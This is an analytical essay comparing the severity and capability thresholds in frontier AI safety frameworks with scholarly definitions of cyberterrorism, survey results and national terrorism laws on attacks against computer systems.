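# Harm thresholds for AI misuse and the definition of cyberterrorism

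## What a harm threshold does, and why compare AI misuse with cyberterrorism

A harm threshold is a rule that sets how bad something must be to trigger a particular response. Safety regulators have long used such rules to decide which accidents they need to hear about. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been writing their own to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. Scholars of cyberterrorism have argued for more than two decades about the similar question of how much harm, and what kind, makes a computer attack an act of terrorism.

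### Misuse, severity and capability

In writing on AI safety, misuse means that a person or group uses an AI model to cause harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) considers two cases, attacks on computer systems and the development of biological weapons. Misuse excludes unintended harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (such as effects on the labour market) in separate sections.

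A frontier AI framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

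These policies leave most AI risks to other rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that they suit risks where the model adds to what attackers could already do, where the harm would be severe and widespread, where a credible path leads to it, and where it would arrive too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. They also concentrate on misuse more than aviation safety rules do, since aviation regulators worry mainly about accidental failure.

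A framework of this kind has two thresholds that are easily confused. The severity threshold is the kind and amount of harm that warrants stricter safeguards. The capability threshold is the level of model ability at which harm that severe becomes realistic. A company cannot test whether a model would cause mass death, but it can test whether the model gives a novice real help in making a known biological agent.

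In its framework, which METR quotes, Google DeepMind derives capability thresholds from severe harm. The company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause such harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need. OpenAI puts a figure on severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, the company uses that figure to set its capability thresholds, not to state how much risk it will accept.

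Capability thresholds go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that clear thresholds for cyber capabilities are inherently difficult to set, partly because defenders keep patching old flaws while new ones appear, so an advanced technique can become routine. Severity thresholds should last longer, since a thousand deaths will be as bad in five years as they are now. Even so, Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

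### The five parts of a threshold

Any harm threshold has five parts: the kinds of harm that count, the amount, the unit (one event or many together), the link between the harm and whoever or whatever is held responsible for it, and the response. Two older rules illustrate these parts. US employers must report certain injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, a regulation in the online federal code (eCFR). The European Union's *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission* lists which accidents must be reported at sites that hold dangerous substances.

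| Part | US workplace injuries | EU industrial accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Death, in-patient hospitalisation, amputation, loss of an eye | Among others: death, injury, property damage, damage to habitats, loss of water, power, gas or telephone |
| Amount | One employee | Among others: one death; six people from the site in hospital, or one from outside it; €2 million of damage on site, or €500,000 outside |
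| Unit | One incident, with a time limit: 30 days for a death, 24 hours for the rest | One accident, with lost service added up across everyone affected |
| Link | The incident is work-related | The harm comes from a major accident at such a site |
| Response | Report to OSHA within 8 hours of a death, 24 hours for the rest | Notification to the European Commission |

The details look arbitrary in places. A US employer must report the loss of a fingertip even if no bone is lost, but a severed ear does not count as an amputation and is reportable only if the worker is hospitalized. A list like this lets an employer decide within hours whether to report an injury without judging how bad it is, and presumably doesn't reflect a view at OSHA that ears matter less than fingertips. The time limits can seem arbitrary too. If a worker dies 31 days after a fall, the employer need not report the death,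 though it must still record it in its injury log. A lung disease that develops over years of breathing dust has no incident from which to count the days. An employer also need not report injuries from a crash on a public road outside a construction zone, however severe, because the crash does not meet the link requirement.

Unlike the US rule, the EU rule counts power outages. An accident that cuts off electricity for more than two hours can qualify even if it hurts nobody. The number of people affected multiplied by the number of hours must reach 1,000. A three-hour outage affecting 400 people meets this threshold, at 1,200, but one affecting 300 people comes to 900 and would have to qualify on some other ground. So a regulator can quantify disruption separately from injury. The outage must still result from an industrial accident, so the rule would not cover a hacker who simply switched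 the power off.

Government definitions are not always that precise. The Frontier Model Forum cites two official definitions of catastrophe. Britain's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. The US emergency agency FEMA includes a wider range of harms, such as damage to "national morale" and to the working of government, but requires only "extraordinary levels" of them and does not quantify morale, which is hard to measure.

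For AI misuse the unit causes the most trouble. Anterola and colleagues write the harm to expect in a year from one type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. A severity threshold can apply to *h*, one attack at a time, or to the yearly total. Suppose that a single attack does $1 billion of damage, and that a million frauds cost their victims $1,000 each. The totals are equal, yet only the single attack would cross a $1 billion threshold set on *h*. The frauds are a case of diffuse harm: harm spread thinly over many people or many acts, so that no single act looks severe. They cross the line only after aggregation, which means adding related small harms together before comparing the total with the threshold.

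The link between the model and the harm is awkward too. Most developers ask what their model adds beyond search engines and other existing tools, and some also compare it with rival models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", where each of several models adds too little risk to cross a threshold but the total risk still rises. The timing of the response also differs. OSHA and the Commission hear about harm after it has happened, while a frontier AI framework has an "if-then" form: if a model reaches a given capability, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back, ideally before anyone is harmed.

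### Cyberterrorism and its neighbours

Cyberterrorism usually means the use of computer attacks to frighten or coerce a government or a population for political, religious or ideological ends. Whiting, Macdonald and Jarvis, in *Cyberterrorism*, trace the word to the 1980s, when Barry Collin is widely thought to have coined it, and report that its meaning is still "hotly contested". Scholars usually distinguish it from cybercrime, cyberwar and hacktivism, as Straub (2020) explains in *Beyond Kinetic Harm and Towards a Dynamic Conceptualization of Cyberterrorism*. Cybercriminals want money. In cyberwar, a state or someone it sponsors attacks another state, whereas cyberterrorists are supposed to be non-state groups or individuals. Hacktivists have political aims but break rules without violence, for example by flooding a website with traffic until it stops working.

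Motive therefore separates cyberterrorism from cybercrime, and the attacker's identity separates it from cyberwar. The distinction from hacktivism depends largely on how much damage the attack does. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning, whose definition of cyberterrorism is the best known, uses a harm threshold, although nobody in the field calls it that. She classes an attack as cyberterrorism rather than hacktivism when the damage is comparable to that of a physical act of terrorism.

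Researchers do not hold to these boundaries very strictly. In a 2017 survey reported in *Cyberterrorism*, Macdonald, Jarvis and colleagues (2018) asked how great a cyberterrorism threat various actors posed. States were rated a high threat by 73.1% of respondents, and terrorist organisations by only 47.5%. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of cyberterrorism that excludes acts by states.

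### What the two subjects have in common

Researchers do not all agree on any case of cyberterrorism. *What is Cyberterrorism?*, by Jarvis, Macdonald and Chen, discusses a 2012 survey in which researchers split 49% to 49% on whether an attack had ever taken place. In the 2017 survey, 64.7% thought one had and 34.5% thought one had not, but the respondents named 26 different incidents between them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was the most common answer, with eight mentions. Straub reports that Stuxnet now generally counts as a state-sponsored attack, so the leading example may be cyberwar rather than cyberterrorism.

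Straub also writes that most experts see no identifiable instance of sophisticated "pure cyberterrorism". That fits badly with the survey, unless "pure" narrows the term considerably. It is safer to say that experts have not agreed on a case than that no case exists.

The reasons the doubters gave Macdonald and colleagues are more useful than the overall split. Six thought past attackers had lacked a political motive or any intention to create terror, and three thought the attackers had been state actors. Five objected that the attacks had involved no violence against people or property, and four that they had not been severe enough. The first two objections concern the kind of actor, the third the kind of harm, and the fourth the amount of harm. These are small numbers, but people who disagree about whether cyberterrorism exists seem to be disagreeing about where to set different parts of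 a threshold.

Because there are so few accepted cases of cyberterrorism, the debate about it centres on fear of large future harms. Whiting and colleagues describe a debate full of hypothetical attacks and historical analogies, especially the "Digital Pearl Harbour". AI developers are in a somewhat similar position. They also work from imagined scenarios, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and the Frontier Model Forum conceded in 2025 that developers had limited evidence for judging how a model could lead to harm. The comparison is limited, though, because less severe misuse of AI already happens. Heath's *Closing the Gap* (2026) describes terrorists using AI since at least 2023 for recruitment, propaganda and planning attacks.

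Both fields also have to decide how to treat non-physical harm. Some scholars of cyberterrorism apply a physical-damage test, under which an attack counts only if it injures people or damages physical things, which the literature calls "kinetic" harm. Others would accept a disruption test, under which serious interference with an important computer system is enough. Straub argues for what could be called a sufficient-harm test, under which an attack counts if it causes serious enough suffering, with or without physical damage. The 2017 survey suggests that many researchers have already abandoned the physical-damage test. When Macdonald and colleagues described a terrorist group that hacks a stock exchange and throws the national economy into chaos, 76.6% of respondents called it cyberterrorism, only slightly fewer than the 81.5% who said the same of a hack that makes two airliners collide.

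AI developers have also dropped the requirement of physical damage, perhaps without noticing. Their severity thresholds typically count economic loss alongside deaths and injuries, and economic loss need not involve physical damage. The thresholds provide much less guidance on fear, distress or loss of trust in public institutions. Can the dispute over whether cyberterrorism requires physical damage help define severity for AI misuse, and in particular settle which non-physical harms are serious enough to count?

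The two literatures developed separately. We know of no published work that applies a definition of cyberterrorism to AI thresholds, and researchers in neither field have yet critiqued the comparison made here. Heath comes closest. He objects that the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk area, and he calls for dedicated testing and intelligence-sharing to address this. His proposals would add a type of attacker to the frameworks but would not specify how much harm the attacker has to do.

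A difference in timing could also undermine the comparison. A scholar who asks whether an attack was cyberterrorism can usually examine the attack, its victims, and some account of who did it and why. A developer has to set its threshold before the attack, when it knows what the model can do but very little about who will use it.

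## Scholars' definitions of cyberterrorism

Most definitions of cyberterrorism involve an attack on computers for political or similar ends, but they differ on what harm the attack must do. Barry Collin defined cyberterrorism as "hacking with a body count", which, taken literally, excludes any attack that doesn't kill someone. Scholars know the phrase second-hand, from a 2002 article by Ballard and colleagues.

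Collin's own examples were looser than his slogan. In *Future of Cyberterrorism*, Collin (1997) imagined a terrorist who hacks the controls of a cereal factory and poisons a nation's children, but he also listed the disruption of international financial transactions, which need not injure anybody. In conference remarks with almost the same title, *The Future of CyberTerrorism*, he dismissed defaced websites and long-distance calls made through a company's hacked voicemail as amateur work, and said a true terrorist goal needs "scale and publicity". But he also said that merely looking at private or military information could be an act of terror.

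### Where the requirement of violence comes from

Mark Pollitt's 1998 definition is more careful and has stayed in use longer. He defines cyberterrorism as a premeditated, politically motivated attack by subnational groups or clandestine agents on information, computer systems, programs or data. The attack must result in "violence against noncombatant targets".

In *Terrorism and IT*, Conway (2003) shows how to arrive at such a definition. She starts from a definition of terrorism in US law, which is premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by the same kinds of actor, and adds Collin's notion of cyberspace as the place where programs run and data moves. Violence is the terrorist's act in the US statute but a result of the attack in Pollitt's version, because data cannot injure a person directly. Anyone applying Pollitt's definition therefore has to show how altering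 the data leads to someone being injured.

Pollitt wanted to distinguish cyberterrorism from computer crime, economic espionage and information warfare. The political scientist Michael Stohl defended the violence requirement on similar grounds. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate its consequences with two cases. Under this view, extremists who hack a stock exchange and cause severe economic damage have not committed cyberterrorism, but they have if they hack an air traffic control system and two airliners collide.

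Other writers doubt that an attack without violence can terrify anyone. James Lewis, a security analyst, argued in 2002 that explosions frighten people and do lasting damage, whereas the victims of a cyberattack might not notice it or might mistake it for a routine outage. Conway quotes a writer in *Jane's Intelligence Review* who wrote that when the power fails, "people light a candle and wait for it to return". These points are fair for small attacks but weaker for large ones, since people would react differently to three weeks without power in January than to a single evening.

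Scholars who require violence also tend to include economic harm in their examples. Conway wrote that attacks must result in death or large-scale destruction. Yet her table of online activism defines cyberterrorism as an attack that results in violence or "severe economic damage", and her example is a major assault on the New York Stock Exchange. Kenney (2015), in *Cyber-Terrorism in a Post-Stuxnet World*, lists physical violence among four essential attributes, though he extends it to cover serious damage to property or critical infrastructure. His three examples are a breached dam, a derailed train, and an attack that wipes out the life savings of millions of bank customers.

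These could be slips, but more likely the authors use physical damage as a proxy for seriousness and drop that requirement, without saying so, when a loss is clearly serious even with no physical damage.

### Denning's "enough harm to generate fear"

In *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism*, Denning (2000) told the US House of Representatives panel that a cyberterrorist attack must do violence to people or property, or at least cause "enough harm to generate fear". Her examples include deaths, explosions, plane crashes, water contamination and severe economic loss. Serious attacks on critical infrastructure might also qualify if they did enough harm. She excluded attacks that disrupt nonessential services or are "mainly a costly nuisance".

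An attack can therefore qualify either by causing violence or by doing enough harm to frighten people. A hacker who derails a train meets the first criterion however the public reacts, while one who empties a country's bank accounts may meet the second without injuring anyone. The second criterion also helps explain why Denning's definition covers threats of attack, since a threat by itself injures nobody.

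Later writers often drop the "or" from Denning's definition. Kenney replaces it with "and", requiring both physical violence and fear that spreads beyond the immediate victims. He also reports that Denning judged that her own examples were not cyberterrorism because they had caused no violence or injury. Denning was less definite when she spoke to the panel. She said that she knew of no attack that had led to violence or injury, but that it was "a judgement call" whether the incidents were "sufficiently harmful or frightening" to qualify. Jarvis and colleagues quote her definition in full but then summarise it as requiring "material or corporeal harm". Severe economic loss fits that phrase only loosely, and fear hardly fits it at all.

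The alternative also has problems, because Denning does not specify whose fear counts or how much fear is required. One of her examples is the Internet Black Tigers, ethnic Tamil guerrillas who in 1998 sent Sri Lankan embassies 800 emails a day for two weeks. As Kenney notes, Denning later wrote that the emails had "the desired effect of generating fear in the embassies". The case has a political aim, an attack on computer systems and frightened victims, but it also looks very much like a nuisance, and not an especially costly one.

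Kenney avoids this result by requiring fear in a wider audience, but that means finding out what the audience felt. In 2007, hackers blocked Estonian banking and government websites after the government removed a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn. Estonia's defence minister said the attacks had caused intimidation and widespread confusion. Kenney found no evidence that Estonians feared immediate physical harm or that the intimidation was widespread, and he cites the US National Research Council's conclusion that the main result was "inconvenience". He may well be right about Estonia, but by looking for fear of physical harm, he applies the physical-damage test again, this time to what people feared. This would exclude an attack that left a population terrified of losing its savings.

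An attack counts as cyberterrorism only if the attacker has the right motive, however much harm it does. Denning put the cost of the ILOVEYOU virus, which reached tens of millions of users in 2000, in the billions of dollars, but she discussed it separately from politically motivated attacks. Kenney gives an example of physical damage from the same year. Vitek Boden, a contractor's former employee whom an Australian local council had refused to hire, took remote control of a sewage system in Queensland and released 800,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks. Kenney excludes this attack because Boden wanted revenge and was not trying to terrorise a wider public.

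### Digital property and "real-world consequences"

By 2007 Denning had changed the kind of harm in her definition. In the version that Jarvis and colleagues quote, the cyberterrorist "commits acts of destruction and disruption against digital property" rather than violence against people or physical property. The loss of the data or the system could now be the harm itself, whereas in 2000 the computer attack had been a means to some further harm.

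Denning still requires the attacks to be "highly damaging", and gives the example of a politically motivated attack on critical infrastructure that costs banks a billion dollars. This is one of the few monetary figures in the debate, though she offers it as a clear case, not a minimum. She also restricts the term to non-state actors, which her earlier wording did not.

Gabriel Weimann defines cyberterrorism almost purely in terms of disruption, as the use of computer networks to damage or disable "critical national infrastructures", including energy, transport and government operations. As Whiting and colleagues point out, this definition requires neither violence nor severe economic harm, and it does not mention motive. Weimann relies on the importance of the target to exclude trivial cases. This works well enough for a national power grid, but less well for "government operations", which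 would presumably include minor services such as a website for renewing fishing licences.

Bryan Foltz's 2004 definition is looser still. It requires a political motivation and an attack or the threat of one, but not physical harm or an intention to frighten. The attacker need only intend to disrupt the political, social or economic functioning of a country, organisation or group, or to bring about violence or "the unjust use of power". The definition sets no minimum level of harm or disruption. Activists who take a rival party's donation page offline for an afternoon intend to interfere with an organisation's functioning, so they would count as cyberterrorists. The criminologist Thomas Holt defends this breadth, arguing that extremists' actions online resemble cybercrime more than bombing.

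In 2021, Plotnek and Slay tried to merge the existing definitions into one. Their definition requires an intent to cause "real-world consequences", which can be physical, psychosocial, political, economic or ecological but must occur outside cyberspace. It partly overlaps with Denning's 2007 definition. An attack that destroyed a valuable data archive but harmed nobody outside the network could meet Denning's definition but not Plotnek and Slay's. Public anxiety would count as a consequence under Plotnek and Slay's definition, but Denning's reference to digital property does not directly cover it. Plotnek and Slay's definition sets no minimum level of consequence either, and almost any successful attack has some consequence outside a computer.

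Foltz, Plotnek and Slay also consider the attacker's intent. Whiting and colleagues call such definitions intent-based, and contrast them with effects-based ones such as Denning's and Weimann's. The difference matters when an attack fails. Suppose a group tries to open the gates of a dam, but an engineer stops it in time. The attempt can still count as cyberterrorism under an intent-based definition, but not under Pollitt's, because no violence resulted.

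### Propaganda, recruitment and fundraising

Scholars also disagree about whether cyberterrorism includes terrorists' online activities other than attacks, such as publishing propaganda, recruiting, raising money and looking up targets. Anna-Maria Talihärm, whose terms Jarvis and colleagues adopt, calls a definition "target-oriented" if it covers only attacks on computers, networks and information, and "tool-oriented" if it covers any use of computers to organize or complete terrorist acts.

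The computer security researchers Sarah Gordon and Richard Ford take the tool-oriented view. They apply "cyberterrorism" broadly, including to the online purchase of plane tickets by the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and reserve "pure cyberterrorism" for attacks on computers.

Scholars describe positions in both this dispute and the one about harm as "narrow" and "broad", which makes the two easy to confuse. The 2001 attacks killed thousands of people, so they pass any test of physical damage, and the only question is whether buying the tickets online makes them *cyber*terrorism. The attack on the stock exchange takes place wholly on computers, so the question there is whether economic damage is enough. A scholar can accept either case as cyberterrorism and reject the other. Denning accepts the billion-dollar banking loss but, as Whiting and colleagues report, classes the use of the internet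 for propaganda as activism.

Conway ranks online activity on a scale of four levels. The lowest is "use", which means expressing ideas and communicating, followed by "misuse", which means disrupting websites or infrastructure, "offensive use", which means theft or damage, and finally cyberterrorism. She found that terrorist groups mostly engaged in "use". The Tamil Tigers, for instance, ran an online shop that sold books, videos and a 2002 calendar.

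Conway defends keeping the levels apart by asking what people would call the same act offline. In 2000 a Pakistani hacker broke into the website of a pro-Israel lobbying group in Washington and published 700 credit card numbers. If he had burgled the group's office for them, she argues, people would have called it a crime and not terrorism. Spreading false rumours by word of mouth is often not even a crime, and she sees no reason to treat online rumours differently. Holt replies that cyberspace is a medium for both communication and attack, so a term for terrorism there has to cover more than the term for physical terrorism does.

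Kenney agrees with Conway that propaganda and fundraising are not cyberterrorism, but he considers them the more pressing danger. He thinks the most immediate online threat from terrorists is their fundraising, target research and recruitment, and that cyberterrorism proper has never happened. Scholars who exclude an activity from the definition therefore do not necessarily think it less harmful. An AI developer who read the definitions as a ranking of harms would reverse Kenney's priorities.

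### What researchers chose in 2012 and 2017

The 2012 and 2017 surveys give some idea of how many researchers hold each view. In 2012, Jarvis and colleagues sent a questionnaire to more than 600 people and received 118 replies from 24 countries. They found respondents by searching the literature on cyberterrorism, listing authors and editors from four terrorism journals, following up recommendations and posting to two mailing lists. The sample was not random, and the researchers did not claim it was strictly representative, arguing that nobody can say exactly who belongs to the field. About 62% of those who gave a location worked in the United States or Britain. The 2017 follow-up by Macdonald and colleagues drew 124 responses from 30 countries, but their report does not describe how they chose whom to ask. The percentages below describe the respondents, and small changes between the years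 may only mean that different people responded.

Both questionnaires offered ten possible elements of cyberterrorism and asked which were important.

| Element | 2012 (115 answers) | 2017 (123 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Political or ideological motive | 87% | 100.0% |
| Digital means or target | 77% | 82.1% |
| Fear as an outcome | 70% | 70.7% |
| Violence against people or property | 47% | 50.4% |
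| Criminality or illegality | 42% | 42.3% |
| Theatrical or performative aspect | 37% | 41.5% |
| Civilian targets | 37% | 39.0% |
| Conducted by a group or organisation | 27% | 35.8% |
| Non-state perpetrators | 35% | 33.3% |
| Random or indiscriminate act | 22% | 23.6% |

In 2012, fewer than half of the respondents chose violence as an element of cyberterrorism. In 2017, 62 of 123 did, the smallest possible majority. By comparison, Jarvis and colleagues cite a well-known review in which 83.5% of definitions of ordinary terrorism mentioned violence or force. In both years, the share of respondents who chose fear was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who chose violence. This is closer to Denning's definition, which accepts either violence or enough harm to generate fear, than to Pollitt's, which requires violence.

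*Cyberterrorism today?* (Macdonald, Jarvis and Lavis, 2022) interprets the two surveys as showing growing agreement on the core characteristics of cyberterrorism, with continuing disputes at the edges. That interpretation is reasonable for motive and digital means. But the 2017 respondents split almost evenly on violence, which is hardly a marginal issue because it determines whether hacking a stock exchange counts as cyberterrorism.

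A respondent can also think an element is important but not necessary. In the 2012 questionnaire, 43 people answered a question about which definitions they preferred to use in their own research. Only 28% of them cited violence as a necessary condition, according to Macdonald and colleagues' report on the survey.

Another question in 2012 asked about abstract combinations of digital and physical preparation, means and target. Among respondents who had chosen violence as an important element, 73% still classed an attack as cyberterrorism when all three were digital. This apparent inconsistency may come from the word "target", which one respondent pointed out is ambiguous. If terrorists hack the system that controls a city's drinking water, their immediate target is digital, but they aim to hurt people.

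In 2017 Macdonald and colleagues used concrete scenarios instead. The perpetrator in each is a terrorist group.

| Scenario | Cyberterrorism | Not cyberterrorism | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks air traffic control; two airliners collide | 81.5% | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Hacks a cereal factory; children fall ill and some die | 81.3% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Hacks the stock exchange; economic chaos and significant damage | 76.6% | 10.5% | 12.9% |
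| Posts gruesome images and threats online to inflame deadly riots | 29.8% | 61.3% | 8.9% |
| Bombs the stock exchange's computer room; nobody dies, same economic chaos | 29.0% | 63.7% | 7.3% |
| Plans to crash a hijacked plane into a city; buys the tickets online | 6.5% | 90.3% | 3.2% |

The cereal factory scenario repeats one that Collin described two decades earlier. Pollitt's definition, which requires violence, would include the air collision but exclude the stock-exchange hack. Among the respondents, removing all the deaths reduced the votes for calling the attack cyberterrorism by only six out of 124. The result does not show how much economic harm is enough, because "significant economic damage" has no figure attached and the scenario describes a whole national economy in chaos. It is unclear how the same people would judge a hack that ruined one regional bank.

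Replacing the hack with a bomb reduced the number of votes far more. Only 36 respondents called the bombing cyberterrorism, although it has the same economic result and also destroys the computers. Some scholars would have agreed with those 36. In the 1990s, Devost, Houghton and Pollard counted a physical attack on a digital target as "information terrorism", and gave the IRA's 1992 attack on London's financial district as an example. Most respondents seem to have reasoned that a bombing is ordinary terrorism whatever its target, not that it is less serious than the hack.

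The responses to the riot scenario suggest that most researchers exclude online incitement from cyberterrorism even during lethal violence. They don't show that most would exclude persuasion that causes deaths. Rioting has already killed several people when the terrorist group, posing as members of one community, posts its images and threatens the other, and nothing in the wording indicates that the posts led to further deaths. Some respondents might have answered differently had the posts clearly caused a massacre, though the group would still have hacked nothing, and the harm would still have depended on what other people decided to do. Respondents also distinguished between uses of the internet, with 37 counting the incitement and eight counting the plane tickets.

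Respondents were asked only whether each act was cyberterrorism, not how bad it was, which limits what their answers can contribute to a severity threshold for AI misuse. The "yes" answers give some evidence about severity, since a respondent who calls the stock-exchange hack cyberterrorism has accepted every part of it, including economic damage as a sufficient kind of harm. The "no" answers don't give the same evidence, because a respondent who rejects the riot posts may think the harm too slight, or may think it grave and object only that no computer system was attacked.

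## Terrorism laws and attacks on computer systems

A legislature that wants to punish cyberterrorism has to specify how much disruption is enough, a question scholars can leave open. The UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have no separate offence of cyberterrorism, but each has a general definition of terrorism that covers some attacks on computers. The UK Parliament adopted its definition in 2000, and the other three countries followed the British model after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

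In 1996 Lord Lloyd, whose inquiry prepared the way for the new British terrorism law, recommended a definition that the FBI was using at the time, which required serious violence against people or property. Carlile (2007) recalls in *The Definition of Terrorism* that Lloyd recognised this wording would not cover the disruption of air traffic control or other vital electronic systems. Parliament added a clause on electronic systems to cover such cases.

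### Section 1 of the UK Terrorism Act

Under section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, an action or a threat of action normally has to meet three conditions to be terrorism. Its aim must be either to influence a government or an intergovernmental body such as the United Nations, or to intimidate the public or some part of it. It must serve a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. And the action must be of one of five kinds:

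- it involves serious violence against a person;
- it involves serious damage to property;
- it endangers the life of someone other than the attacker;
- it creates a serious risk to public health or safety;
- it is "designed seriously to interfere with or seriously to disrupt an electronic system".

The clause on electronic systems sets a lower threshold than the others because, as Jarvis and colleagues point out, it applies whether or not the attack endangers life or property. An attack on air traffic control that put passengers at risk would already count under the clause on endangering life, so the electronic-system clause mostly matters for attacks that put nobody in danger.

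The clause also covers any electronic system, however unimportant. The word "seriously" applies to the interference and not to its consequences, so shutting down a minor server completely could qualify. The attack doesn't have to succeed either. Hardy and Williams (2014), in *What is 'Cyberterrorism'? Computer and Internet Technology in Legal Definitions of Terrorism*, note that the words "designed to" make the attacker's intention enough. They imagine the hacker collective Anonymous threatening to disrupt the Zimbabwean government's web servers in protest against then-President Robert Mugabe. This could be terrorism under UK law, because the Court of Appeal held in 2007 that "government" includes dictatorships.

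Hardy and Williams quote section 1 without subsection (3), which matters for the comparison with physical attacks. Under that subsection, an attack with firearms or explosives for one of the listed causes can be terrorism even if the attacker did not aim to influence a government or intimidate the public. There is no such exception for hacking, so a prosecutor would have to prove that aim against someone who hacked a stock exchange, but not against someone who bombed its computer room. The law is therefore more lenient towards hacking in this respect, although it is stricter in another.

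The Act's definition of terrorism sets the scope of various offences and powers, though terrorism is not itself an offence under the Act. Many of these offences and powers apply long before an attack. Preparing an act of terrorism carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and someone who only researches how to disrupt a system could commit the offence of collecting information useful to a terrorist.

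### One attack under six definitions

Suppose a group opposed to coal mining floods a large bank's website with traffic and keeps it offline for a day. The group threatens to do it again unless the government stops licensing new mines. The attack injures nobody and destroys no data, and the bank's branches and cash machines keep working.

In the UK this is probably terrorism. The group has a political cause, wants to influence the government, and has seriously disrupted an electronic system. If it had only wanted the bank to stop lending to mining companies, the case would be much weaker. A bank is not a government, so the prosecutor would have to show that the group meant to intimidate the public or a section of it, such as the bank's customers.

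Australia's definition, in section 100.1 of its Criminal Code, requires the attacker to intend to coerce a government, influence it by intimidation, or intimidate the public. An aim to influence is not enough. The attack must also actually disrupt the system, although a threat can still count. The section names six kinds of system, including financial systems and those used by essential public utilities, but it introduces the list with "including, but not limited to", so other kinds can also qualify.

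The coal group's best defence in Australia would be the exemption for advocacy, protest, dissent and industrial action. The protest need not be lawful, but the exemption does not apply if the protesters intend to kill or seriously injure someone, endanger another person's life, or create a serious risk to public health or safety. Hardy and Williams welcome the exemption but warn that courts had not yet tested it, and that a nurses' strike could lose its protection because of the health and safety exception.

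Canada protects fewer systems. Under section 83.01 of its Criminal Code, the attacker must intend and cause serious interference with an "essential service, facility or system", public or private. Hardy and Williams find it unclear whether the system must be essential to the country or only to its owner. A national payment network would surely qualify, but it is doubtful that a bank's website would if customers could still use the branches. Canada's exemption for protest has terms like Australia's but applies only to the disruption clause, while Australia's covers every kind of action.

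The Canadian definition is broader than the British one in another respect. The intent it requires can be to compel "a person" or a domestic organisation, so a campaign aimed only at the bank could meet that condition.

New Zealand's law comes closest to a physical-damage test. Disrupting infrastructure counts as terrorism only if it is likely to endanger human life, which excludes the attack on the bank. Hardy and Williams consider this too narrow, because it would also exclude an attack on the financial system that threw the national economy into chaos.

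They leave out the United States because its law has a different structure. Federal law contains several definitions. Section 2331 of Title 18 of the US Code requires violent acts or acts dangerous to human life, so it would not cover the coal group. Section 2332b instead defines a "federal crime of terrorism" as any of a list of existing offences, if the offence is calculated to influence or affect government conduct by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against that conduct. The list includes intentional damage to computers, and US law counts making a system unavailable as damage.

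Computer damage is on that list only when it has certain results, including physical injury, interference with medical care, a threat to public health or safety, damage to some government computers, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. Financial loss alone is not enough. The attack on the bank might therefore qualify if it disabled ten servers but not if it disabled nine, though the number of servers seems a poor measure of the harm done. Section 2332b requires no political or ideological cause and has no exemption for protest.

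The European Union's 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires member states to treat certain acts as terrorist offences. These include illegal interference with information systems if the attacker uses a purpose-built tool to affect a significant number of systems, the attack causes serious damage, or the target is critical infrastructure. The act must also be one that, given its nature or context, "may seriously damage a country or an international organisation". The attacker must aim to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation, or seriously destabilise the basic structures of a country or international organisation. One day without a bank's website could hardly damage a country seriously, so the coal group would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

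| Definition | Is disruption alone enough? | Which systems? | Is protest exempt? | Bank website offline for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, even if the attack fails | Any electronic system | No | Probably terrorism |
| Australia | Yes, if it happens or the attacker threatens it | Any electronic system | Yes, unless meant to kill, injure or endanger | Probably not, if a court accepts that it was protest |
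| Canada | Yes, if intended and serious | Essential services, facilities and systems | Yes, on similar terms | Probably not |
| New Zealand | No, it must be likely to endanger life | Infrastructure facilities | Partly: protest alone does not prove terrorist intent | No |
| US, section 2332b | Yes, with one of the listed results | Most computers | No | Possibly |
| EU directive | Yes, if it could seriously damage a country or international organisation | Information systems, with extra conditions | No express exemption | Almost certainly not |

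Hardy and Williams propose a definition that combines the Canadian and New Zealand approaches. The attacker must intentionally cause serious interference with an essential service, facility or system, and the interference must be likely to endanger life or cause significant economic or environmental damage. The definition would exclude the attack on the bank's website but include one that brought down the stock exchange. Public fear would not count as a harm, although the attacker might still have to intend to intimidate the public.

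### The complaint that the UK clause is too broad

The day after the UK Act came into force in February 2001, The Register's *Hackers are terrorists, says UK law* (2001) criticised it for putting hackers on a level with the IRA. A notice from the law firm Pinsent Masons, *UK law makes hacking an act of terrorism*, had a similar headline but explained that hacking counts as terrorism only when it has the aim and cause the Act requires.

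The aim and motive requirements in the UK definition exclude thieves and teenagers who hack out of boredom. They protect protesters much less, because protesters usually have a political cause and want to influence the government.

Lord Carlile examined the clause in 2007 as independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, an outside lawyer who reports on how these laws work. He thought "influence" was a rather low threshold and suggested replacing it with "intimidate". But he wanted to keep the clause on electronic systems, because attacks on internet providers, financial exchanges, or the controls of power and water supplies could do huge economic damage and injure people. These are all major systems, so they are a good argument for a clause like Canada's, but not for covering every electronic system, as the British one does.

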